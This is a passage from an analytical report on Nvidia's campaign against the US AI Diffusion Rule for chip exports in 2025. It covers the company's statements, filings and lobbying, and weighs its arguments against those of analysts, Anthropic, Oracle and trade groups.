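Nvidia praised Trump before he had said what he would do about the new rule, and it was not certain that he would oppose it. Goldman thought he might be as hawkish as Biden, since he had chosen critics of China such as John Ratcliffe and Mike Waltz for senior posts. He might also like having chip licences to bargain with in trade talks. In Congress, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China had just urged the Commerce Department to use the demand for American AI to pull countries away from Beijing,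 as Hawkins and Leonard reported.

### Why the tone was unusual

Goldman called the blog post "unusually blunt". Nvidia had seldom taken public positions on Washington's policy debates and had often left trade associations to argue for it. The post is the only one under Finkle's name on Nvidia's blog. Huang had not endorsed anyone in the 2024 election. In early December 2024, an interviewer from *Wired* asked him how the Biden administration's latest controls on chipmaking equipment and software would affect Nvidia. He replied that dealings with the administration "have been great", and the audience laughed.

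Nvidia's opposition to the rule differed greatly from its response to the controls of 2022 and 2023. Its main answer to the first AI-chip controls was to redesign its chips for China. In 2022 it spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets that Goldman cited. The 2023 controls covered the redesigned chips too, and on 23 October the government cancelled the grace period, telling Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to five of its products. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose to $500,000 that year, still a small sum for a firm of its size.

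One reason for the change is that Nvidia could not answer the new rule as easily by redesigning its chips. A weaker chip was worth selling in China because Nvidia could not sell its best ones there, but it would have appealed little to customers in Switzerland or India, who had until then been able to buy an H100. By 13 January 2025, Nvidia also had little to fear from offending Biden's officials, who had a week left in office. In 2022 and 2023, those officials still decided on its licence applications and wrote the next set of controls.

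Other chipmakers spoke mainly through their Washington trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which also opposed the rule. On 8 January, according to Hawkins and Leonard, it said officials should not rush such a large change "out the door" during a presidential transition without proper industry input. After the rule's release, the association's president, John Neuffer, said the rule gave up important markets to foreign competitors. These arguments about timing and competition are close to Nvidia's, but in the passages the press quoted, the association neither praised Trump nor attacked Biden by name. In its formal comment of 15 April, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) began by accepting that export controls are an important tool of national security, which Finkle had not done.

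### What Nvidia told investors

Four days after the blog post, Nvidia described the rule in very different language, without the words "morass" or "overreach". Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, signed the company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file to tell investors about important events. She set out which products would need a licence worldwide and when the requirement would begin, and said that Nvidia supported the safe and responsible development of AI.

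Nvidia's securities filing is a better guide than its blog post to what the company thought the rule covered, because the post was written to persuade, while a company that misleads investors in a filing can end up in court. The filing's product list includes the A100, H100, H200 and new Blackwell chips, as well as smaller data-centre chips such as the L4 and a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Ada. The list, which was not meant to be complete, includes no GeForce gaming cards, although Finkle had complained that the rule would control technology found in gaming PCs. In the annual report, Nvidia did name one GeForce card, the RTX 4090, among the products covered by the October 2023 controls.

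Kress also told investors that the incoming Trump administration might modify the rule or withdraw it "altogether". Nvidia evidently thought withdrawal worth mentioning from the start, but such caution is standard for an unfinished regulation and does not show that the company had been promised anything.

The filing also covers a regulation of 16 January that required chip factories and packaging companies to check their customers more carefully. Nvidia did not fight this regulation, which the Biden administration issued in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule. The company expected no effect on its business because BIS had already put it on the list of approved chip designers.

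Nvidia was gloomier in its annual report, where it said that existing export controls had already harmed its competitive position and that further changes could do more damage over the long term. It warned that it might be left with stock it could not sell and shut out of all or part of the Chinese market, the Middle East and the countries in "Tier 2" of the new rule. It gave no dollar figure for any of this. The passage shows that Nvidia saw the Tier 2 limits as the same kind of threat as the limits that had already cost it sales in China. It is not a forecast, because companies list every serious risk in such reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

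The report also gives some background to Huang's later comments on Chinese competition. Nvidia sorted its competitors into five groups and listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in four of them: AI chips, cloud companies that design their own hardware, processors based on designs from the British company Arm, and networking equipment.

Kress had promised in January that Nvidia would give feedback on the rule during the public comment period. It is unclear whether the company submitted a comment in its own name. It could also argue against the rule through the Semiconductor Industry Association or directly to officials.

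### Huang's meeting with Trump

Huang did not attend Trump's inauguration on 20 January, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon did. He was in Asia on a trip he had planned around the Lunar New Year. He had already said that he would be delighted to be invited to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort. *Nvidia CEO Huang meets Trump at White House on Friday* (Lai, Hawkins and Wingrove, 2025) reports that the two men met for the first time on 31 January, at the White House.

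The meeting came at the end of a week in which Nvidia's shares lost 16 per cent. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an AI model that seemed to rival American ones at a fraction of the cost, and investors wondered whether AI developers would still need so many expensive chips. Officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained banned Nvidia chips through Singapore. Two days before the meeting, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, had promised senators a "very strong" response to DeepSeek's suspected evasion of export controls. As secretary, he would be in charge of BIS.

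Neither side mentioned the AI Diffusion Rule in its public statements about the meeting. An Nvidia spokesperson said the two men had discussed semiconductors, AI policy and the importance of American leadership in technology. Trump told reporters that the meeting had gone well but that he would "eventually" put tariffs on chips, which would hurt Nvidia because it relies on factories in Taiwan. When someone asked about tighter limits on chip exports to China, he talked about tariffs again.

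One unnamed person told Lai and colleagues that the meeting, called to discuss AI policy, had been in preparation for several weeks and that DeepSeek had not prompted it. Another told Reuters that Trump and Huang had talked about DeepSeek and possible restrictions on AI chip exports, as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. The two accounts are compatible, since a meeting planned as a general conversation about AI policy could also have covered DeepSeek.

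The phrase "restrictions on AI chip exports" could refer to either of two disputes. Reuters mentioned controls due that spring that were meant to keep advanced computing power in the United States and allied countries, which fits the AI Diffusion Rule and its May compliance date. But some of Trump's officials also wanted to restrict the weaker chips that Nvidia still sold in China. Huang probably raised the rule, since Nvidia had "lobbied furiously" against worldwide controls in the preceding weeks, according to Lai and colleagues. No public evidence shows what he asked for or how Trump answered.

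### Huang's remarks in April

By spring Nvidia was fighting both the AI Diffusion Rule and restrictions on its sales to China. In April the government began to require licences for sales of the H20 chip to China. Shortly before, an unnamed source had told NPR that the White House had dropped the idea after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres (republished by OPB, 2025).

On 30 April, fifteen days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Huang was in Washington for the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and members of Congress. He told reporters there that he wanted the administration to change the rules on AI exports (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). The United States, he said, needed "to accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world". He was using a word from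 the title of the Biden administration's rule, which rationed chips, to argue for selling more of them.

Huang seemed to assume that the existing rule was finished. He said he did not know what "the new diffusion rule" would look like, but that it would have to recognise how much the world had changed since "the previous diffusion rule". The previous rule was still legally in effect, and the Commerce Department would not announce its withdrawal until 13 May. Huang was also asking for less than Finkle's language in January might suggest. He said that a new version should suit American companies better, but did not call for the government to stop regulating chip exports to the rest of the world.

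Huang described China's progress as the main change in the world. "China is not behind," he said, then added that it was "right behind us" and very close. He singled out Huawei, which had begun designing its own AI chips. In January Finkle had dismissed the rule as an "anti-China" measure in name only and had talked mostly about government overreach. Huang argued that if American companies could not supply the world, Huawei might, which better suited an administration that cared a great deal about beating China. Whether Huawei could do so was one of the main disagreements between Nvidia and the rule's defenders.

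When asked about Trump's tariffs, Huang did not complain, although Nvidia faced possible tariffs on almost everything it sold. He said that policy should support manufacturing in the United States and that he was certain Nvidia's products could be made there. TSMC had already started producing some chips in Arizona. His answer was tactful because it let him agree with Trump about manufacturing while asking him to change the AI Diffusion Rule.

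### The lobbying disclosures

US law requires companies to report their lobbying every quarter, and these reports are the best evidence that Nvidia lobbied officials directly. Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for January to March, which Finkle signed on 25 April, lists an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security with the number 00636. That number comes from the Federal Register's reference for the AI Diffusion Rule.

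Nvidia reported lobbying on export controls and related trade issues with both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and three White House bodies: the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce could rewrite the rule, and the White House could direct it to do so. The report does not give dates, officials' names or details of what was discussed.

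The lobbying report names only two lobbyists. One was Finkle, who had written the January statement. The other was Stewart Barber, who had spent most of the first Trump administration inside it, working for the US Trade Representative from 2017 to 2019 and then in the White House until January 2021. The report does not list Huang or mention his meeting with Trump, even though it took place in the same quarter.

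Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying in those three months, according to Quiver Quantitative, a website that tracks lobbying filings. A year earlier, it had paid two outside firms $80,000 each, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Its spending then fell by about a third in the quarter when the administration withdrew the rule and tripled the next quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

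| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying | Export controls at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, full year | $90,000 | First AI-chip controls on China |
| 2023, full year | $500,000 | Controls extended to about 45 countries |
| January to March 2024 | $160,000 | 2023 controls in force |
| January to March 2025 | $940,000 | AI Diffusion Rule published, compliance due in May |
| April to June 2025 | $620,000 | Withdrawal announced on 13 May |
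| July to September 2025 | $1.9 million | Rule on the books but not enforced |

The total for early 2025 covered more than the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia reported lobbying under five headings, including energy, the workforce and defence, and did not say how much it spent on each. Zafar connected the spending with the restrictions on the H20, but those came on 9 April, after the quarter ended. Nvidia may well have been trying to prevent them, since officials had been working on the plan for months. But the AI Diffusion Rule is the only pending regulation the company identified by number.

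These were small amounts by the standards of large technology companies. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis for the campaign group Issue One, put Nvidia's spending at $1.6 million in the first half of 2025. That was 388 per cent more than a year earlier, but Microsoft spent $5.2 million and Meta $13.8 million. The $940,000 was about 0.002 per cent of Nvidia's $44.1 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025.

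Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described how technology companies had learned to succeed in Trump's Washington by spending record amounts, visiting the White House and flattering the president. Nvidia did all three in 2025, but at different times. Finkle praised Trump a week before the inauguration, and Huang visited the White House eleven days after it. Nvidia spent the most only after the administration had stopped enforcing the rule. In the quarter when the rule was withdrawn, Nvidia spent little more than half as much on lobbying as AMD, a smaller competitor that reported $1.1 million.

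## Nvidia's arguments and the replies

Nvidia's main arguments were that the rule controlled technology found in gaming PCs, did nothing for US security and would push customers towards Chinese chips, and that officials had drafted it in secret without proper legislative review. The argument about Chinese chips matters most because, if Huawei could have supplied the capped countries, the rule would have cost American companies sales without limiting anyone's access to computing power. Nvidia also stood to lose money from the caps, though probably less at first than its tone suggested.

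### Gaming PCs

In his statement for NVIDIA, Finkle complained that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". The rule's text gives this a little support. The worldwide licence requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which included Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, so on paper a shop in São Paulo needed a US licence to import one.

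In practice it did not, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) simultaneously extended the Advanced Computing Authorized exception to every destination outside Tier 3. The exception had previously applied only to the countries that needed licences under the 2023 rule. For gamers, the two changes cancelled out. Only sales to China and the rest of Tier 3 changed. Exporters already had to notify BIS before sending the fastest gaming cards there, and they now had to add details such as memory speed and whether the buyer would put the cards in a cluster. BIS expected the extra information to bring quicker answers and more approvals.

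But Finkle carefully referred to technology found in gaming PCs rather than to the PCs themselves. Nvidia uses the same generation of chip design in its GeForce cards, the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card and the small L4 data-centre chip, and it listed the last two among the products the rule affected. BIS separated such products partly by how the manufacturer marketed them, which is an awkward way to divide a single family of chips.

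Heim expected it to get more awkward because, he said on ChinaTalk, chips were improving exponentially and more software was using AI, so a future high-end Apple processor might cross the threshold. Buyers might also join many small computers into a cluster. This is a reasonable argument for raising the threshold from time to time, but Finkle didn't make it. His claim was misleading about what the rule did to gamers in January 2025.

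### Security

Finkle also said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". The best case for this starts with the existing controls, which by 2025 already required a licence to sell an H100 to a Chinese company, even for a data centre in Singapore. Smugglers were breaking that law, and a cap on chip exports to Switzerland would not make them obey it. BIS already had too few people to enforce the existing rules, and the new rule would also require it to process applications from around the world. Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips abroad, which Heim said the rule did not cover.

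The main reply is that BIS could not enforce the old controls because it did not know where the chips were. An ordinary buyer in Malaysia needed no licence, so a Chinese company that hid behind a local subsidiary never had to deal with BIS. In the rule's preamble, BIS cited press reports of Chinese companies doing this and argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let it see where advanced chips were, who bought them and how they were used. Goodrich compared enforcing the old controls to finding a needle in a haystack. BIS had asked the industry in 2023 for other ideas, including controls built into the chips, and he described the response as lukewarm. He thought that without such controls, Washington could get the information only through a licensing scheme of this kind.

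Nobody outside the supply chain knew how much diversion there was. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on the same podcast that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He believed that much of it served ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. A good part of what he described was lawful renting rather than smuggling. When the historian Chris Miller asked what share of the chips going to Tier 2 countries ended up in Chinese hands, Goodrich replied that only the chip suppliers and server makers could see the numbers.

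The most detailed account of smuggling is in *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the AI company Anthropic sent to BIS on 29 April. Its examples vary in strength. One is a Singapore fraud case over $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek. Singapore was in Tier 2, so the rule would have applied directly. The small-order exception allowed each buyer about $40 million of chips per year, so smugglers relying on it would have needed roughly ten front companies to move that much, and BIS would have received a certificate for each.

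Another example is a South Korean company that sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million. That is about $226 a chip, when an H100 cost around $25,000, so these cannot have been top AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1, where the rule changed least. The best-known item in the comment, a smuggler with a fake pregnancy bump, comes from a news story about ordinary Intel PC processors.

Anthropic also argued that earlier controls had worked. It cited figures from Epoch AI showing that American developers had increased their training computation fivefold each year, while Chinese developers had increased theirs threefold. Over three years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 4.6. But Epoch dated the Chinese slowdown to late 2021, nearly a year before the first AI-chip controls. The controls therefore can't have started the slowdown, though they may well have prolonged it.

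The case for the rule went beyond preventing smuggling. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a paper for RAND, Heim described computing power as leverage that the United States could use to shape where AI developed. On ChinaTalk, he explained that individual chips are small and hard to track, but a data-centre operator that depends on continued US approval has a reason to check its own customers. BIS would have had a continuing relationship with the operator instead of making a single decision at the border.

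Anthropic put more weight on location. It warned that America could become a net consumer of foreign computing power within three to five years, and compared AI data centres with solar panels and batteries, which American companies invented and Chinese companies now dominate. That forecast seems too gloomy, since America had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The underlying worry about location is easier to defend, because chips and electrical equipment were scarce and a cluster built in Riyadh used parts that a cluster in Texas would need.

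Heim's remark about renting needs a qualification. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), another comment dated 29 April, treated the control on model weights as a check on remote access. If a Chinese company rented chips to train a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold, US law would cover the finished weights and the company could not lawfully transfer them to China. The control did not cover smaller models or everyday use. A developer could probably have avoided it by publishing its weights, as DeepSeek did.

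Finkle was wrong that the rule would do "nothing" for US security, because it would have required licences or certificates for sales in Singapore and Malaysia, where diversion was a known problem. It is much less clear that BIS needed to cap chip sales to about 150 countries to get this benefit.

### Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips?

Finkle spoke only in general terms about American competitiveness, but by February 2025 Rhodium Group listed the risk that the caps would help Huawei among Nvidia's reasons for opposing them, and Huang pressed that argument in April. The argument is plausible. The countries most likely to hit a cap, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, had money, energy and existing ties to Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies had won contracts to build telecoms networks around the world while Washington was still deciding how to respond. A government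 planning infrastructure for decades might prefer a worse chip from a seller who would not cut off its supply.

On paper, Huawei also had something to sell. The table uses figures that Anthropic collected. Speed is in trillions of 16-bit operations a second.

| Chip | Year | Speed | Power in watts | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
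| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |

Around 2020 Nvidia's and Huawei's chips were about equally fast. By 2024 Nvidia's best chip was eight times as fast as its predecessor in the table, while Huawei's was less than two and a half times as fast as its own. Huawei made up for this by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system combines 384 of its 910C chips, which gives it about 1.7 times the raw speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but the chips draw more than three times the power. Anthropic counted the extra power as a weakness. That weakness would have mattered less in the Gulf, where energy was plentiful and the caps would hurt most.

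Huawei's real problem was how few chips it could make. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025, a month after the withdrawal, that Huawei could make only about 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying "at or below 200,000", with "most or all" of them going to companies in China.

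A 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so 200,000 of them would total roughly 2.5 billion TPP, enough to fill the caps of just over three Tier 2 countries. Huawei would have had to export everything it made to reach that total, and Chinese customers badly wanted the chips. They had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20s in early 2025, before the US government began requiring licences for them in April. An H20 has less computing power than a 910C, but the orders still show that Huawei was far from having chips to spare.

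Kessler's number is an official estimate, and officials who run export controls have some reason to say the controls are working. But he had no obvious reason to defend the AI Diffusion Rule, which his own department had just abandoned. He also warned Congress against a "false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

Other evidence from the time supports this. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, made Huawei's chips without access to the most advanced manufacturing machines. Anthropic put the share of working chips on one Ascend production line at 20 per cent and said it had not improved in five years. Rhodium Group cited a *Financial Times* report that the share had risen from 20 to 40 per cent in the past year. The figures conflict, and the *Financial Times* relied on anonymous sources, but by either figure SMIC was discarding more than half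 of what it made.

Each Ascend chip also needed high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor, and Huawei bought these from South Korea. Rhodium Group explained that the US restricted such sales in December 2024, six months after the press had reported the plan, so Huawei had plenty of time to stockpile them. The stockpile could support production in 2025 but not indefinitely.

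Chinese chips were also little used abroad. Goodrich said that nobody had found a large AI data centre outside China running on Chinese chips. Heim searched a database of about 700 AI systems, about 260 of which listed hardware, and found two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910. Rhodium Group's investment data showed Huawei building data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, but none had the equipment for AI.

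Switching to Huawei was also hard. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and would have had to rework their programs for Huawei's MindSpore. Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand would have the engineers to do this.

He thought buyers in early 2025 who wanted to avoid the paperwork would most likely choose another Nvidia chip, the H20. The rule did not cap it, and it was good at running trained models.

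Later evidence mostly confirms that Huawei was weak in 2025. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei's top AI chips contained parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so even its small output depended partly on foreign companies. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June 2026 that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He quoted an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

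However, even a small share of the world market could have supplied a few important customers. At about 60,000 TPP each, 160,000 B300s would fill twelve country caps. Goodrich described how Beijing might tell Chinese companies to make do with H20s, send the Ascends it saved to a handful of showcase projects abroad, and then point to those projects as proof that the American policy had failed. Heim thought the most likely way for the rule to go wrong was for officials to assume that because China could not fill the gap now, it never would. He wanted intelligence agencies to watch for Chinese AI chips abroad and BIS to adjust the limits if they appeared.

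The argument is stronger for AI models than for chips. In a CSIS analysis of the rule, Barath Harithas (2025) expected the exemption for published weights to draw Tier 2 countries towards open models, where Chinese developers were the most active contributors. He also thought these countries might form a "Third Way" bloc instead of choosing between Washington and Beijing.

DeepSeek's R1 model, released a week after the rule, gave this argument some support. Anyone could download R1, and Rhodium Group saw its rapid adoption as a challenge to the idea that American models would be the world's default. But people mostly ran it on Nvidia chips, so a country could move towards Chinese AI without Nvidia losing a sale. That may be why Huang talked about Huawei and not about DeepSeek.

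Supporters of the rule argued that it would instead push companies away from Chinese suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that Tier 2 companies had to cut their ties with Chinese suppliers before they could become validated end users. Most would probably have accepted this condition as long as Huawei had nothing comparable to offer. Nvidia's forecast that Chinese chips would supply the capped countries was wrong for 2025 and 2026. Whether it would have come true by 2030 depends on what Chinese factories can produce and whether later administrations would have loosened the caps in time.

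### Secrecy and Congress

Finkle complained that officials drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review." The charge about legislative review is easier to settle than the one about secrecy, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had already given BIS the power to write such rules without a vote in Congress. Section 1762 of that act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal, invite comments and wait before a rule takes effect. BIS had issued the AI-chip controls of 2022 and 2023 in the same way.

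It is fair to ask whether Congress should have delegated so much. Lawmakers who voted in 2018 for controls on sensitive technology may not have imagined quotas for 150 countries. The exemption also meant that BIS did not have to publish a proposal and therefore did not have to analyse the effects on small businesses, and it prepared no such analysis. It estimated that the rule would lead to 800 additional submissions, or about five for each Tier 2 country. That looks low for a system in which every small order needed a certificate, and public comments might have produced a better estimate.

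The usual excuse for skipping advance notice is also weaker here. BIS has argued that notice gives buyers time to stock up, but in this case it gave them 120 days anyway. Anthropic said Chinese firms were stockpiling aggressively before the May compliance date. BIS seems to have foreseen the problem for the caps, since it said exports would count against them from 13 January. But it said it would measure each country's total by adding up licensed chips, and most exporters would not need licences until 15 May. It is unclear how BIS would have counted the chips shipped between those dates.

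The rule's text was secret, but the government had made its plan public. In December 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Sullivan had publicly promised a "new global approach to AI diffusion", and its article already mentioned country caps and controls on AI models as pending proposals. The departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies had worked on the policy with BIS for a year. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) called this "a broad interagency process". The White House also said it had talked to companies and members of Congress for ten months.

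These talks were no substitute for publishing a draft. Nvidia and other large companies could get a meeting with officials, so Nvidia had less reason than most companies to complain about secrecy. A cloud start-up in Warsaw probably could not get a meeting, and it had no text to respond to until the rule was already law. After the release, the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments and announced an online public briefing. The official record contains 67 comments, a modest number for a regulation that covered most of the world.

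### What Nvidia stood to lose

Nvidia has not published its sales to Tier 2 countries. It reports revenue by customers' billing location, but the chips often go elsewhere, so outsiders can only roughly estimate those sales. SemiAnalysis found that Tier 1 had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. If chip sales followed capacity, Tiers 2 and 3 together bought less than a quarter of the chips, and China, with 17 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, accounted for much of that. An estimate of 5 to 15 per cent for Tier 2 seems reasonable, though the evidence for it is weak.

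The caps threatened only part of those sales. If all 150 or so Tier 2 countries had used their full caps, they could have bought about 7.5 million H100s in three years, worth nearly $190 billion. Most would never have come close to their caps. American cloud companies could also have kept building in these countries without counting toward the caps. The sales at risk were those to a few governments and local companies with very large plans.

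In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates planned to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At $30,000 a chip, the rough price Heim gave for data-centre GPUs, these would be worth about $15 billion a year, or between 8 and 9 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its early 2025 rate. If the chips were Blackwell B200s, one year's imports would be more than twenty times the country's three-year cap under the rule. Validated end users could have imported some of these chips, but only with several approvals and in much smaller annual quantities.

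Even so, the caps might have cost Nvidia very little in the short run, because it could not make enough chips. Suppose it can produce 5 million a year and customers want 7 million. If a cap blocks orders for 500,000, Nvidia still has orders for 6.5 million and sells everything it makes. Once it can produce 7 million, the same cap costs it 500,000 sales, or $15 billion at $30,000 each. Anthropic's comment described American AI companies as short of chips and expected demand to stay ahead of supply for years. (Anthropic was one of those companies, so fewer foreign buyers would have suited it.)

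Patel thought this was too simple. A chip that Nvidia could not ship to Malaysia needed a building and a power supply somewhere else, and Western countries were short of both. He expected the rule to hurt Nvidia's finances more than those of most other companies. His point is a good one for 2025, but according to a summary on CNAS's website, chip production itself had become a binding constraint by 2026. Nvidia would probably have found other buyers for most of its chips in the rule's first two years, perhaps at slightly lower prices.

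The losses would have grown over time, partly because of how BIS measured the caps. A cap that allowed a country roughly $1.25 billion worth of H100s would, by CSIS's projection, allow only 6,400 of the newest chips by 2027. At $30,000 each, those would bring in less than $200 million. Nvidia could charge more for a better chip, but it would need to charge about $195,000 per chip to bring in the same $1.25 billion.

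The rule would also have strengthened Nvidia's largest customers. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said that a country like Brunei would have to rent from Amazon instead of building its own cloud with Nvidia's help. The House Select Committee on China noted in its letter that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were designing chips to compete with Nvidia's. Direct sales to governments made Nvidia less dependent on these companies. Huang had spent two years encouraging governments to build "sovereign AI", meaning computing power under their own control, and the caps applied to this kind of customer.

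Nvidia's commercial interest explains why it chose these arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong. Heim and Goodrich wondered how much companies were complaining about real losses and how much they were taking advantage of a change of administration. Goodrich advised listeners to watch what the companies told shareholders, because some had publicly called earlier controls catastrophic and later told investors the controls would have no effect. Nvidia's annual report did not quantify the effect of the Tier 2 limits.

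### Critics and supporters without Nvidia's interest

Some analysts outside the chip industry reached conclusions close to Nvidia's. In a February 2025 report, Rhodium Group called the rule "highly interventionist" and said that its caps and ratios defied market logic in some cases and might soon be obsolete. Rhodium expected trouble with other governments if they came to see access to computing power as a right. It also thought foreign competition authorities might object to a system that favoured large American cloud companies, and noted that the rule gave Tier 2 countries no way to move up to Tier 1.

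Rhodium Group had a deeper doubt about the rule's premise that the United States would keep its near-monopoly on advanced AI chips long enough to set terms for everyone else. Japan and the Netherlands still allowed their companies to service the chipmaking machines they had sold to China, and that help could let SMIC gradually improve. Goodrich, who supported the rule, agreed that the whole policy depended on the equipment controls and compared it to a house of cards.

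Rhodium Group's position differed from Finkle's. It thought the rule's goals fit well with an "America First" policy on AI and expected Trump's officials to simplify the rule, not give up the controls. It was just as wary of the other side's motives, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, had an obvious interest in holding back foreign rivals, especially Chinese developers who gave their models away.

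Egan, writing for CNAS two months after the withdrawal, similarly warned that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and create demand for computing power from outside the United States. She said some close allies were already calling for such computing power. She wanted Washington to promote American AI abroad, with security conditions, while keeping the largest training clusters at home and in the closest allied countries.

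Several of the rule's supporters also wanted changes. In its April comment, CNAS endorsed the rule's aims but urged officials to design a version that BIS had the staff to enforce. CNAS proposed keeping cap-like limits for countries that might overtake the United States in AI, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and making small sales easy everywhere else. That would have removed much of the burden on countries such as Portugal and Switzerland, which were not suspected of trying to overtake the United States.

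Anthropic asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders, because smugglers could exploit the allowance of 1,700 H100s a year per buyer. It also asked for more money for enforcement. It proposed letting countries with good security and export controls move to a better tier, while countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host more than 50,000 chips from American companies. CNAS and Anthropic both opposed pausing the rule while officials rewrote it, because buyers would use the time to stockpile chips.

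In May 2025, when the administration seemed ready to repeal the rule completely, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined alternatives, including a new system of country tiers. It warned that without a general framework, officials would have to conduct dozens of negotiations and make thousands of licensing decisions without enough staff. They might then give away valuable technology for worthless trade concessions, or accidentally stop chip exports by letting a backlog build up.

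## Objections from other technology companies

Oracle, which sells business software and cloud computing, publicly attacked the AI Diffusion Rule nearly three weeks before Nvidia did. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, AMD and most of the industry's trade associations objected too. Almost all of them disliked limits on sales to friendly countries, but they disagreed about the rest of the rule. Oracle wanted officials to scrap the rule and start again, whereas Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards, which it expected to meet.

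### Oracle and the leaked draft

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, criticised the draft rule on the company's blog on 19 December 2024. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), he called it the worst technology idea in the government's history, worse than the Clipper Chip, an encryption scheme from the Clinton years. The draft favoured 20 partner countries, including Poland and Switzerland, but BIS moved both to Tier 2 in the final rule.

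Glueck's main argument was that a buyer who can't get fast chips can link together more slow ones. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game, and concluded that subsidised Chinese suppliers could compete even with inferior chips. This works for a single customer, but to serve many, Chinese suppliers would have needed far more chips than American suppliers would, and Huawei could make only about 200,000 in 2025.

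His second post, on 5 January, was angrier and more detailed. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 per cent. If he meant sales, this can't be right, because Tier 1 had more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Even if American firms had lost every customer elsewhere, they would probably have lost less than a quarter of the market. The figure is closer to the share of countries in Tier 2, which Glueck later counted as 143 out of 184.

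He was more convincing about data centres. He said thousands of commercial sites did not meet the FedRAMP High standard that the rule required of validated end users, and had no reason to, because that standard was meant for US government data. He also asked how the rule would treat clouds built for foreign governments, or cloud equipment inside a bank's own data centre, both of which Oracle sold.

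Glueck did want the United States to restrict the use of AI chips abroad for designing weapons of mass destruction and developing frontier models. He thought officials should concentrate on data centres large enough to train such models, because these use too much power to hide.

On 4 February, in *America Last* (2025), Glueck asked the Trump administration to withdraw the rule entirely, publish a proposal and consult the industry before issuing anything else. He wrote that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days. His request was plainer than the one in Nvidia's January statement.

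### The trade associations' letters

Five trade associations wrote to Biden's chief of staff and national security adviser on 20 December 2024. Their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), asked the administration to reconsider the draft and warned that country caps would drive partners to Chinese suppliers. The associations understood that officials had classed the rule as "not economically significant", which allowed officials to skip public participation. The threshold for a significant rule was $200 million, while a single country cap was worth about $1.25 billion over three years.

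The letter also objected that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including their competitors', to know whether a country had reached its cap. The final rule largely dealt with this, since BIS planned to publish the running totals, but TechNet, one of the five associations, repeated the complaint in March.

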